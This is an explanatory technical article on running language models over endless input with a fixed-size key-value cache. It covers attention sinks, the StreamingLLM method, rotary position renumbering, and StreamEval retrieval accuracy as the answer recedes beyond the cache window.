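# Streaming language-model inference with a fixed-size key-value cache: how well models retrieve what lies far back

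## The key-value cache and the problem of endless input

Streaming inference means running a language model on input that has no set end, such as a conversation that lasts for days or a server log that keeps growing. Almost all large language models are wholly or partly transformers, which store a record of every token (a word or piece of a word) they have processed in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the input, so a long enough stream will fill any machine's memory. One common remedy is to fix the cache's size by keeping the entries for the first few tokens and the most recent ones, and deleting those in between. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, StreamingLLM, and showed that models from four families made stable predictions with it on more than 4 million tokens of text. NVIDIA, Intel and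 Hugging Face have since added it to their software for running models. With this method, though, the model can no longer look up a fact in the deleted stretch.

### What the cache holds

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters of English per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in the model with 8 billion parameters). Each layer contains an attention step, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately.

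In the attention step, the layer multiplies each token's current vector by learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, compares this to a database, where a query finds the entry with the same key and returns its value. A database needs an exact match. Attention takes a graded one, the dot product of query and key, and returns a weighted mixture of all the values. For the newest token, at position $t$, the output is

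$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range, since the dot product of two random vectors with entries of variance one has variance $d$. This is still the formula of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. A layer runs several such computations side by side, each with its own query matrix, and each of them is an attention head.

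The sums stop at $t$ because a model that generates text from left to right cannot use tokens that do not exist yet. A new token therefore does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens at any layer, so the system can compute them once and store them. These stored keys and values are the key-value cache. The system can discard each query after computing its token's output, because later tokens need only the earlier keys and values. By Serret's count, generating $N$ tokens takes on the order of $N^3$ operations if the system recomputes everything at each step, and $N^2$ with a cache.

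Eviction permanently removes a token's key and value from the cache. In the same formula, an evicted token has no term in either sum, so its weight is exactly zero, however well its key would have matched a later query.

### How large the cache grows

The size of the cache is a plain multiplication. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions. Every token leaves a key and a value in each head, and each number takes 2 bytes:

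$$32\times 8\times 128\times 2\times 2 = 131{,}072\ \text{bytes per token}$$

At 128K tokens (131,072, or roughly half a million characters of English), the cache takes 17.2 GB. *KV-Fold* (Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) measured 17.18 GB on this model. The paper gives the rate as 0.134 KB per token, but its own calculation of 131,072 bytes shows that the unit should be MB. The cache at this length is larger than the model's parameters, which take about 16 GB at 2 bytes each. At a million tokens it would need 131 GB. A cache limited to 1,024 tokens takes 0.13 GB, however long the stream is.

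Llama-3.1-8B needs relatively little cache memory per token because it uses grouped-query attention. It has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values. Vicuna-7B, an older model of similar size without this sharing, needs 524,288 bytes per token by the calculation in *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025), four times as much as Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-V2 is a far larger model but needs only 69,120 bytes per token because it compresses keys and values into one short vector per layer. Singh (2026) points out in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that such designs reduce the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows linearly with the number of tokens.

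A large cache takes up memory and also slows generation, because the chip must read all of it to produce each token. Singh gives the memory bandwidth of an NVIDIA H100 accelerator as 3.35 TB per second. At that speed, reading 17.2 GB takes about 5 milliseconds per token, and reading 0.13 GB takes about 0.04 milliseconds. The parameters also take about 5 milliseconds to read, so at 128K tokens the full cache roughly doubles the minimum time per token. When a server handles many users at once, it can read the parameters once for all of them, but it must still read each conversation's cache separately.

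### Training length and rotary positions

Even on a machine with unlimited memory, a model would often fail on input longer than its training length, the maximum length of the sequences it was trained on. For Llama 2, this was 4,096 tokens. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reproduces the published settings of Llama-3.1-8B, which list an original length of 8,192 tokens and a maximum of 131,072.

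The trouble comes largely from the way the model represents position. Nothing in the attention formula depends on order: if the stored keys and values changed places, the output would be the same. Most open models therefore use rotary position encoding, which splits every query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair, like the hand of a clock, through an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model then takes the dot product of a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the two rotations partly cancel:

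$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k)=q\cdot(R_{n-m}k)$$

Li (2026) derives in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that the score depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions in the text.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. In Llama 2, the fastest turns by one radian per token, while the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full circle, so it covers only about 27 degrees within the training length. Li reports a calculation that 36 of the 128 dimensions in each of this model's heads never complete a turn during training. At a distance of 10,000 tokens, these slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. In *Jet-Long*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute erratic attention scores to such unfamiliar angles and add a second cause, unrelated to rotation: as the number of keys grows, the softmax flattens and spreads its weight over irrelevant tokens.

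How soon this becomes a problem varies. Tang and colleagues measured prediction error as perplexity (defined below; lower is better) on 100 books with Qwen3-8B-Base, an Alibaba model with a training length of 32K tokens. Perplexity was 9.25 at 32K tokens and 9.18 at 64K, twice the training length, but it rose to 19.21 at 96K and 79.37 at 128K. Rescaling the angles raises the limit. Tang and colleagues used this method to extend a larger Qwen model from 256K tokens to a million, with some loss of accuracy. An endless stream eventually exceeds any such limit, and the cache keeps growing as the stream continues.

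### Four ways to process a stream

Xiao and colleagues compare four schemes for a stream of $T$ tokens and a budget of $w$ recent tokens, where $T$ is much larger than $w$.

Full attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and compares each new token's query with every stored key. For $T$ tokens, this takes about $T^2/2$ comparisons per head, and both obstacles described above apply in full.

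The simplest way to limit the cache is to keep only a fixed number of recent tokens, dropping the oldest each time a new one arrives. Memory and work per token then stay constant, but the model's predictions become drastically worse as soon as the first tokens of the text leave the cache, because of the softmax in attention.

A recomputed window avoids the collapse by running the model afresh on the last $w$ tokens for every new token, as though they were a complete short text, and keeping nothing from the previous step. Predictions stay good, and no position exceeds $w$. But each step takes about $w^2/2$ comparisons instead of $w$. With a window of 1,024 tokens, the total attention work is greater than that of full attention until the stream passes about a million tokens.

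The sink-and-window cache keeps the first few tokens of the stream along with the recent window. These first tokens are called sink tokens because they draw heavy attention regardless of their content. The notation 4+1020 means 4 sink tokens and 1,020 recent ones. The model numbers tokens by their place in the cache, not in the text. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 of the text and the model is working on token 9, these eight tokens get positions 0 to 7, with no gap. Distances therefore never exceed the size of the cache, so the stream can run past the training length as long as the cache is smaller than that length. To do this, the system stores the keys unrotated and rotates them at each step to match their current positions.

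| Scheme | Tokens within reach | Attention comparisons per head | Cache after 1 million tokens (Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024-token budget) | Prediction on a long stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | all $T$ | about $T^2/2$ | 131 GB | fails well past the training length |
| Recent window only | last $w$ | about $Tw$ | 0.13 GB | collapses |
| Recomputed window | last $w$ | about $Tw^2/2$ | 0.13 GB, rebuilt at every step | stable |
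| Sink-and-window cache | first $s$ and last $w$ | about $T(s+w)$ | 0.13 GB | stable |

On a single NVIDIA A6000 card with Llama-2 models, Xiao and colleagues found the sink-and-window cache up to 22.2 times faster per token than the recomputed window. The number of operations suggests a much larger speedup. The measured one is presumably smaller mainly because the card processes the whole recomputed window in parallel, while a step that handles one token spends its time waiting for memory.

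The two stable schemes, the sink-and-window cache and the recomputed window, have almost the same tokens within reach, but those tokens' keys and values differ. A sink-and-window cache keeps keys and values that were computed while earlier, now evicted tokens were still present, so they may carry traces of those tokens. Recomputing the window removes any such traces, because the keys and values are computed again from only the tokens in the window.

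### Perplexity and retrieval accuracy

"Stable" in the table refers to perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. The evaluator feeds the model a text of $T$ tokens, notes the probability $p$ that it gave to each actual next token, and computes

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The expression inside the exponential is the average loss in nats. Retrieval accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the answer appears at a known place earlier in the input. In a needle test, for example, the evaluator hides a sentence containing a made-up number in a long book and, after the full text, asks the model for the number.

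A model can do very well on the first measure and fail the second completely, because perplexity is an average and most tokens are easy to predict from the text just before them. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens contains, near its end, a five-digit number that also appeared at the beginning, and each digit is one token. A model that can still read the beginning predicts the digits almost perfectly, while one that can't must guess, with a one-in-ten chance of getting each digit right. Guessing adds $5\times\ln 10\approx 11.5$ nats to the total loss, or 0.00115 per token, which raises a perplexity of 10.00 to 10.01. No one would notice that increase on a graph, but the chance of getting the whole number right has fallen from near certainty to one in 100,000.

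Perplexity shows the same insensitivity in real comparisons. *Giraffe* (2023), which tests models with extended context, reports that perplexity rises sharply when the input is too long for the model to handle. Within the workable range, the paper finds that perplexity reflects a loss of context use less clearly than a line-retrieval task does, and ranks the models differently. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses LongPPL, a variant that reduces this problem by averaging over only the tokens that a reference model predicts reasonably well with the full text and clearly better than with a nearby chunk of it. Even long documents can contain few such tokens, and the study skips any example with fewer than ten because the estimates become unstable.

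Nadali and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on three book excerpts, comparing a cache that keeps all 128K tokens with a 4+1020 cache. The average loss was 2.46 nats with the complete cache and 2.66 with the small one, or perplexities of about 11.7 and 14.3. The spread between excerpts (0.12 and 0.17 nats) is nearly as large as the difference between the caches. The small cache held less than one percent of the text at any moment, and the model using it recovered none of the numbers hidden beyond its window, yet its average loss was only 0.20 nats higher.

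## How keeping the first few and the most recent tokens keeps a model stable

Removing the first four tokens from a 1,024-token cache makes a model's predictions much worse, even though they take up only 0.4 percent of it. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B over a 65,000-token book with a cache of that size. Perplexity was 5.40 when the cache kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 (4+1020), but 5,158 when it kept only the most recent 1,024. The extra loss is about 6.9 nats per token, compared with the 0.20 nats that Nadali and colleagues measured for a 4+1020 cache.

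### How losing one token changes all the other weights

The softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, even when none of the earlier tokens is relevant. In practice, most of the surplus attention goes to the first token. Xiao and colleagues measured the share of the 4,096th token's attention that goes to the first token in Llama-2-7B, averaging over 256 texts. The share was high in every layer except the bottom two, and often more than half.

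A made-up example shows what happens when such a token disappears. Head A's query matches one recent token, and head B's matches nothing useful. The second column gives the exponentials of the scores, which the softmax adds up in its denominator.

| | Exponentiated score | Weight before eviction | Weight after eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A: first token | 70 | 0.70 | none |
| Head A: matching token | 20 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
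| Head A: all other tokens together | 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Head B: first token | 95 | 0.95 | none |
| Head B: all other tokens together | 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Removing a token with weight $a$ multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-a)$. This factor is 3.3 for head A and 20 for head B.

Evicting the first token does harm because it amplifies some attention heads much more than others. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens, so attention paid to it adds little to the output. If its value were zero, then before the eviction head A would put a total weight of 0.30 on tokens that contribute to the output, and head B only 0.05. After the eviction, both would put 1.00 on them, and the irrelevant mixture from head B would enter the layer's output at full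 strength. Later layers then receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. They compute new keys and values from these vectors, so the error enters the cache and affects later tokens.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3-8B that left the first token, the attention sink, in place but cut its average share of attention from 0.675 to 0.049. No other token became the sink instead. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely they spread, rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, equivalent to going from about 4 equally weighted tokens to about 47.

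### How many sink tokens a model needs

Xiao and colleagues concluded that the position of the first tokens matters more than their meaning. When they replaced the first four tokens of a book with line breaks and kept those in the cache, perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as the 5.40 with the original words.

They then tested different numbers of sink tokens on 400,000 tokens of text from books. The cache held a total of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

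| Sink tokens kept | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.90 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 3,359.95 |
| 1 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 11.88 |
| 2 | 12.12 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 10.51 |
| 4 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 9.59 |
| 8 | 12.02 to 14.98 for these three models | | | 9.54 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend four sink tokens based on these results, but only Llama-2-7B clearly needs more than one. The other three models recover fully with a single token. Models also differ greatly in how badly they do without any sink tokens. Falcon-7B gets noticeably worse at predicting text, while Llama-2-7B becomes useless at it.

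Xiao and colleagues suggest that some models need several sinks because their training sequences didn't consistently start with the same token. Llama 2's developers put a start marker before each paragraph but then cut the text into chunks, so the first token of a chunk was usually more or less random. If this explanation is right, a model trained with a fixed first token should need only that token as a sink. Xiao and colleagues tested this prediction on small models (described below).

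### Why the first token becomes a sink

Xiao and colleagues argue that training most easily turns the first token into a sink for surplus attention because every later token can attend to it. Softmax is part of the cause, since it forces the attention weights to add up to one. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid function that scored each token separately, without that constraint, no sinks formed. In their small models with ordinary softmax attention, the sink appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and then grew stronger. Even when they fed Llama-3-8B random tokens, 91 percent of its heads had a sink at the first token, compared with 99 percent for natural text.

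This leaves open what sets the first token apart, since the same word later in the text usually gets no special attention. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, separated two possible signals. One is the token's position number, which determines how far rotary encoding rotates its key. The other is that the first token puts all its attention on itself, because tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens.

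The researchers used 100 texts of 64 tokens, without start markers, and counted the attention heads in which a token received more than 0.3 of later tokens' attention on average. In one experiment, they rotated the first token's key as though the token were at a random later position. In another, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself.

| Model | First token, normal | First token, key rotated for another position | 16th token, normal | 16th token, forced to attend only to itself |
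|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 91% | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |

Changing the position number made little difference in four of the models and strengthened the sink in Mistral-7B. Forcing a token in the middle of the text to attend only to itself created a sink there in all five models, though only a weak one in Mistral. Kiya and colleagues think the decisive feature is an unmixed value. An ordinary token's attention output blends the values of many tokens, while the first token's output consists only of its own value. They supported this with texts that repeat a single token, where every value is the same and blending has no effect. Every position behaved like a first token until a different token interrupted the repetition. This result was consistent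 in three of the five models, but in Mistral and Pythia it depended on which tokens were chosen.

Next, in the early layers, a few entries of the first token's vector grow to thousands of times the usual size. Because each layer normalises vectors before computing keys, these entries dominate and the others, which differ from word to word, shrink to almost nothing. Gu and colleagues found that the resulting key is short but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which gives it a high score with almost all of them. This would explain why a line break works nearly as well as the original word. Sinks can probably form in other ways, since some models keep a strong sink even when an architectural change removes most of the large entries.

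Some tokens also become sinks because of what they are. In the table, Mistral-7B has almost no sink at the first position, but 98 percent of its heads have one there when the text begins with the model's usual start marker. When Kiya and colleagues moved that marker to the 16th position, 64 percent of the heads had a sink there. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar result for an end-of-text marker, which became the strongest sink in 88 to 95 percent of tests on ordinary models wherever it was placed. The conclusion from the line-break test, that tokens at the start are interchangeable, therefore holds for ordinary words but may not hold for special markers. A system that streams text through Mistral would do well to keep the start marker among its sink tokens.

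These findings also help explain why a recomputed window is stable without any saved sink tokens. Each time the model reprocesses the last $w$ tokens from scratch, the first of them attends only to itself and becomes a new sink. In a window-only cache, the oldest remaining token keeps the key and value computed when it could still attend to many earlier tokens, so giving it position 0 does not turn it into a sink.

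One common explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head do nothing. A head that matches closing brackets to opening ones, for example, has nothing to do at most tokens, and attending to a sink with a nearly empty value keeps its output small. MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes a related benefit. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and in a deep model too much mixing would blur the differences between them. A sink slows this mixing, so a small change to one token affects the others less. The two explanations are compatible, since a head with almost no output also mixes in almost no information from other tokens. The article reports sinks in 80 percent of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation.

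### What the sink tokens contain

A sink-and-window cache never deletes its sink tokens, but they cannot store information about later text, because later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones. If the user gives a password at token 5,000, the sink tokens contain no trace of it at token 50,000.

The sink tokens don't seem to carry much information about their own content either, since their value vectors are short and the model still works when line breaks replace them. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) also concludes that sinks stabilise attention without gathering information.

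In some transformers, attention sinks carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) examined image models and found two kinds of sink that look alike in a plot of attention weights. Some had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal ones, which let heads output almost nothing. Others had values of ordinary length and passed the same information to many parts of the image. A sink in an image model can collect information from the whole picture because every token can attend to every other. The first token of a language model can't, because it can't attend to the tokens after it.

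### The algorithm step by step

StreamingLLM needs no retraining. For a cache of $s$ sink tokens and $w$ recent tokens, every layer goes through the same steps for each new token:

1. **Append.** The layer computes the new token's query, key and value. It adds the value and the still unrotated key to the end of the cache.
2. **Evict.** If the cache now has more than $s+w$ entries, the system deletes the oldest one after the sink tokens.
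3. **Renumber.** The system numbers the remaining entries 0, 1, 2 and so on, without gaps.
4. **Rotate.** It rotates each key to match its new number, and the query to match the last number.
5. **Attend.** The layer computes the softmax over these entries and adds up the weighted values.

In the earlier example from Xiao and colleagues, the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 when token 9 arrives. This is a 4+4 cache because, with the new token, it holds the first four tokens and the four most recent.

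| Token in the text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the cache | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Distance from token 9 in the text | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance from token 9 in the cache | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Renumbering shortens the distances to the sink tokens and leaves the distances between recent tokens unchanged. With a cache of 4 sink tokens and 1,020 recent tokens, renumbering puts the first token of a million-token text 1,023 positions from the newest one instead of almost a million. The model's training included distances of 1,023.

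When token 10 arrives, token 6 leaves the cache and token 7 moves from position 5 to position 4, so its key needs a smaller rotation than before. Each step requires one extra rotation per cached key, so the extra work per step does not grow with the length of the stream.

The method also works with ALiBi, the position scheme of the MPT models, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. The system measures distance by position within the cache, which keeps the penalty on the sink tokens constant. If it used true distances, the penalty would keep growing until the sink tokens received no attention, and the model would presumably collapse as if they had left the cache.

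### What goes wrong when positions do not match

Poudel (2025), in *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has a limit of 8,192 tokens, on conversations of more than 30 turns. Without eviction, the model was repeating the user's request word for word by the ninth or tenth turn, when the cache held more than 8,800 tokens. At over 15,000 tokens, it produced strings of meaningless characters.

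One eviction method kept the 99 percent of tokens that had received the most attention and closed the gaps between them. The output often became repetitive and incoherent, although removing so few tokens should have been nearly harmless. A cruder method kept only the first 2,000 tokens of the conversation and deleted over 6,000. When the user asked for a sales pitch, the model with the full cache repeated the request, while the one with 2,000 tokens wrote a sensible pitch.

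Poudel attributes the failure of the first method to scrambled positions. Cached keys keep the rotations for their old positions, but the software numbers the next token by counting the tokens that remain. Suppose the system deletes 80 scattered tokens from a cache of 8,000, numbered 0 to 7,999. The next token gets the number 7,920, while the latest key in the cache may still have the rotation for 7,999. That key would then be 79 positions ahead of the new token, which never happens in training. If the system instead keeps the first 2,000 tokens as a block, their rotations match positions 0 to 1,999, and the next token correctly gets 2,000.

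The experiment does not prove that positions were the cause. Poudel applied the 99 percent method to caches that were close to the model's limit, and the evidence consists largely of individual conversations. The natural comparison would have been a version that rotated the keys to their new positions. StreamingLLM offers indirect support for the explanation, because the model remains stable even though its cache has a gap of up to millions of tokens. Gaps are evidently harmless as long as the rotations match the new numbering.

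### Perplexity and speed on long streams

Xiao and colleagues tested StreamingLLM on a stream of 4 million tokens made up of 100 books, and perplexity fluctuated only where one book ended and the next began. They used models from the Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 70 billion parameters. On texts of 20,000 tokens, StreamingLLM's perplexity nearly matched that of the recomputed window.

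A larger cache did not always lower perplexity. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 9.32 with 4 initial and 1020 recent tokens (4+1020), 9.08 with 4+2044 and 9.59 with 4+4092. For MPT-7B, perplexity rose with every doubling of the cache, from 14.12 with 4+252 to 14.99 with 4+2044. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not make full use of the text they have.

The 22.2-fold speedup over the recomputed window is the largest value in their measurements, and the advantage is smaller with a smaller cache.

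### Models with a built-in sink

Since a trained model looks for somewhere to put surplus attention, its developers can provide a place for it from the start. Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters each to compare ways of doing this. One was an ordinary model. The second had a sink token, a learned placeholder at the beginning of every training text. The third used a softmax with an added 1 in the denominator:

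$$a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{1+\sum_{i\le t}\exp(s_{ti})}$$

where $s_{tj}$ is the score of token $j$. The weights can now add up to less than one. The effect is the same as adding an imaginary token whose key and value are zero, because its score is then 0 and $\exp(0)=1$. The table gives the perplexity on one book.

| Model | 0+1024 | 1+1023 | 2+1022 | 4+1020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
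| Softmax with an added 1 | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

As Xiao and colleagues had predicted, the model with the learned sink token needed only that one sink token, and it did about as well as the ordinary model on seven standard benchmarks. But if the token leaves the cache, this model collapses far more severely than the ordinary one. Adding a second learned sink token did not help, and the model then depended on both.

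Adding 1 to the softmax denominator was less successful, perhaps because 1 is so small next to the other terms. For a head with 1,024 cached tokens to leave 95 percent of its attention unused, the exponentials of its scores would have to add up to about 0.05, which requires an average score near −10. Relying on an initial token with a high score may be easier to learn.

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b avoid this difficulty by replacing the 1 with a number that each head learns. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this learned term in the softmax denominator lets a head attend to no token. If the term is $\exp(b)$, then $b=0$ gives the added 1, and $b$ near 10 would let the head in the example leave 95 percent of its attention unused while the other scores stay around zero. The term comes from the model's parameters, so eviction cannot remove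 it. This is useful in gpt-oss because every second layer attends only to the latest 128 tokens and soon loses the start of the text. MIT Han Lab points out that a learned sink token is more flexible, because its score can differ from one query to the next, but requires changing the training texts.

Another approach is to scale down a head's output after the head has computed it. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer learns to compute from the current token. When its gates are near zero, a head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses this design, according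 to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*.

How much a gate weakens the sink depends on its design. When all heads shared the same gates, the first token still received 30.1 percent of the attention, and when the gates did not depend on the current token, it received 36.4 percent. Both results fit the idea that sinks let individual heads do nothing for particular tokens. A gate on the values, applied before attention combines them, shrank the very large entries from about 1,050 to 125 but left 29.7 percent of the attention on the first token, so a model can have a strong sink without entries of that size.

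In the layer with the strongest sink, the first token received 83 percent of the attention in the ordinary model and 4 percent in the gated one. Evicting a token with share $a$ multiplies the other weights by $1/(1-a)$, so evicting the first token would multiply them by 5.9 in the ordinary model and by only 1.04 in the gated one. A gated model should therefore depend much less on keeping its first tokens.

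Qiu and colleagues describe their models as free of attention sinks, but later work found a weaker effect. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, gating reduced the attention on the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4, but the sink stayed in the same place. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce the reduction in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, but their models had only about a million parameters, so this is weak evidence against a result at 15 billion parameters.

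Removing most of the sink did little to improve how well models used long texts within the training length. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 79.8 at that length on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and reasoning tests, and their ordinary model scored 79.5. When the researchers stretched the position encoding to reach 128,000 tokens without more training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary model 31.7. They suggest that the ordinary model's sinks had adapted to the encoding's original rotations and worked less well with the new ones.

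## Retrieval accuracy as the answer recedes: the StreamEval experiment

A model with a sink-and-window cache can run on an endless stream, but it loses access to most of what it has read. Xiao and colleagues measured this loss with StreamEval, a test in which the model reads a long list of lines and answers a question after every ten lines. When the answer was always 20 lines back, the models still answered reasonably well after about 120,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers moved the answer so far back that it had left the cache.

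### How StreamEval works

Xiao and colleagues modelled StreamEval on LongEval, a benchmark in which a model reads many similar lines and then recalls one of them. For example, in *LongChat Lines*, a public dataset in the LongEval style, each line pairs a random label, such as "ruthless-closet", with a random number, such as 35504, and the model has to give the number that belongs to a certain label. Neither general knowledge nor the neighbouring lines help, so the model has to find the right line. A 100-line prompt from this dataset takes about 2,400 tokens, and each line in StreamEval takes 23.

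StreamEval inserts a question after every 10 new lines, as might happen in a long conversation, whereas LongEval has a single question at the end of the text. A stream of 120,000 tokens holds about 5,200 lines and 520 questions.

In the main version, the answer to each question is 20 lines (460 tokens) back. Xiao and colleagues chose a short distance because they expect real users to ask mostly about recent information. Full attention failed when the stream passed the model's training length, and a cache of recent tokens alone failed when the stream outgrew the cache. Accuracy with the sink-and-window cache stayed reasonable as the input approached 120,000 tokens.

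This is evidence that the model still works after a very long input, but not that it can remember text from far back, because the answer is never more than 460 tokens away. After 120,000 tokens, the model needs only the last 0.4 percent of what it has read. A model that started afresh before each question, with only the latest 30 lines as input, would have all the information it needed.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, give a short proof that a model can keep predicting well on a text of any length while remembering almost none of it. The proof considers a text in which each token depends only on the $W$ tokens before it, and a model that stores only those $W$ tokens and predicts as well as they allow. Its predictions never get worse, however long the text becomes. But if a random symbol is put into the text and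 the model is asked for it when it is $W+1$ tokens back, the model can only guess. In a real transformer, however, the cached states of later tokens may carry traces of earlier ones, so it takes an experiment to find out how much a given model retains.

### Accuracy at greater distances

For the second version, Xiao and colleagues varied the query-answer distance from 20 to 1,000 lines and tried four cache sizes. They used Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct, a variant of Llama 2 that handles 32,000 tokens. The ordinary Llama 2 would have limited the cache to 4,096 tokens. They report 100 samples per setting, each with 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

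| Distance in tokens | Distance in lines | 4+2044 | 4+4092 | 4+8188 | 4+16380 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 20 | 85.80 | 84.60 | 81.15 | 77.65 |
| 920 | 40 | 80.35 | 83.80 | 81.25 | 77.50 |
| 1,380 | 60 | 79.15 | 82.80 | 81.50 | 78.50 |
| 1,840 | 80 | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 | 73.80 |
| 2,300 | 100 | 0 | 61.60 | 50.10 | 40.50 |
| 3,450 | 150 | 0 | 68.20 | 58.30 | 38.45 |
| 4,600 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 62.75 | 46.90 |
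| 9,200 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.70 |
| 13,800 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28.50 |
| 18,400 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A window of $w$ recent tokens holds $w/23$ lines, so accuracy should drop to zero when the answer is about that many lines back. The zeros match this prediction for all four caches.

| Cache | Lines in the window ($w/23$) | Longest distance with correct answers | Shortest distance with none |
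|---|---|---|---|
| 4+2044 | 89 | 80 | 100 |
| 4+4092 | 178 | 150 | 200 |
| 4+8188 | 356 | 200 | 400 |
| 4+16380 | 712 | 600 | 800 |

With the smallest cache, the cut-off must lie between 80 and 100 lines, but with 4+8188 it could lie between 200 and 400, so that column would also agree with many other predictions. The true limit is probably a little below $w/23$, because the questions also take up room in the window.

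A score of zero is strong evidence here because the model got none of the many questions right. Lucky guesses are unlikely to matter. If the numbers run up to about 50,000, as in *LongChat Lines*, a random guess is right about once in 50,000 attempts. But because the score counts only complete numbers, it cannot show whether the model remembers part of a number. A model that still had some idea of the first digit would also score zero. Tests with a few answer options are better suited to detecting such partial memory.

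Each cell in the table seems to be based on about 2,000 scored answers rather than 10,000, because all 26 nonzero percentages are multiples of 0.05. With 10,000 answers, they could be any multiple of 0.01. The standard error would then be about one percentage point, or somewhat more because questions from the same sample share most of their text. This is still small enough to take the larger irregularities in the table seriously.

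### Losses inside the cache

Even when the answer was in the cache, the model often missed it. When the answer was 20 lines back, accuracy was 85.80 percent with the smallest cache and 77.65 percent with the largest. The only difference was how much older text the cache held. The smallest cache had room for 89 lines and the largest for 712, all with the same format and nearly the same words.

Dilution in the softmax is one possible reason. If the number of competing keys grows eightfold and their scores stay similar on average, the matching key's score must rise by $\ln 8\approx 2.1$ to keep the same attention weight. Tang and colleagues named this effect as one cause of failure on long inputs. It can't be the whole explanation in StreamEval, because at 40 and 60 lines the 4+4092 cache did better than the 4+2044 cache despite holding twice as many competing keys.

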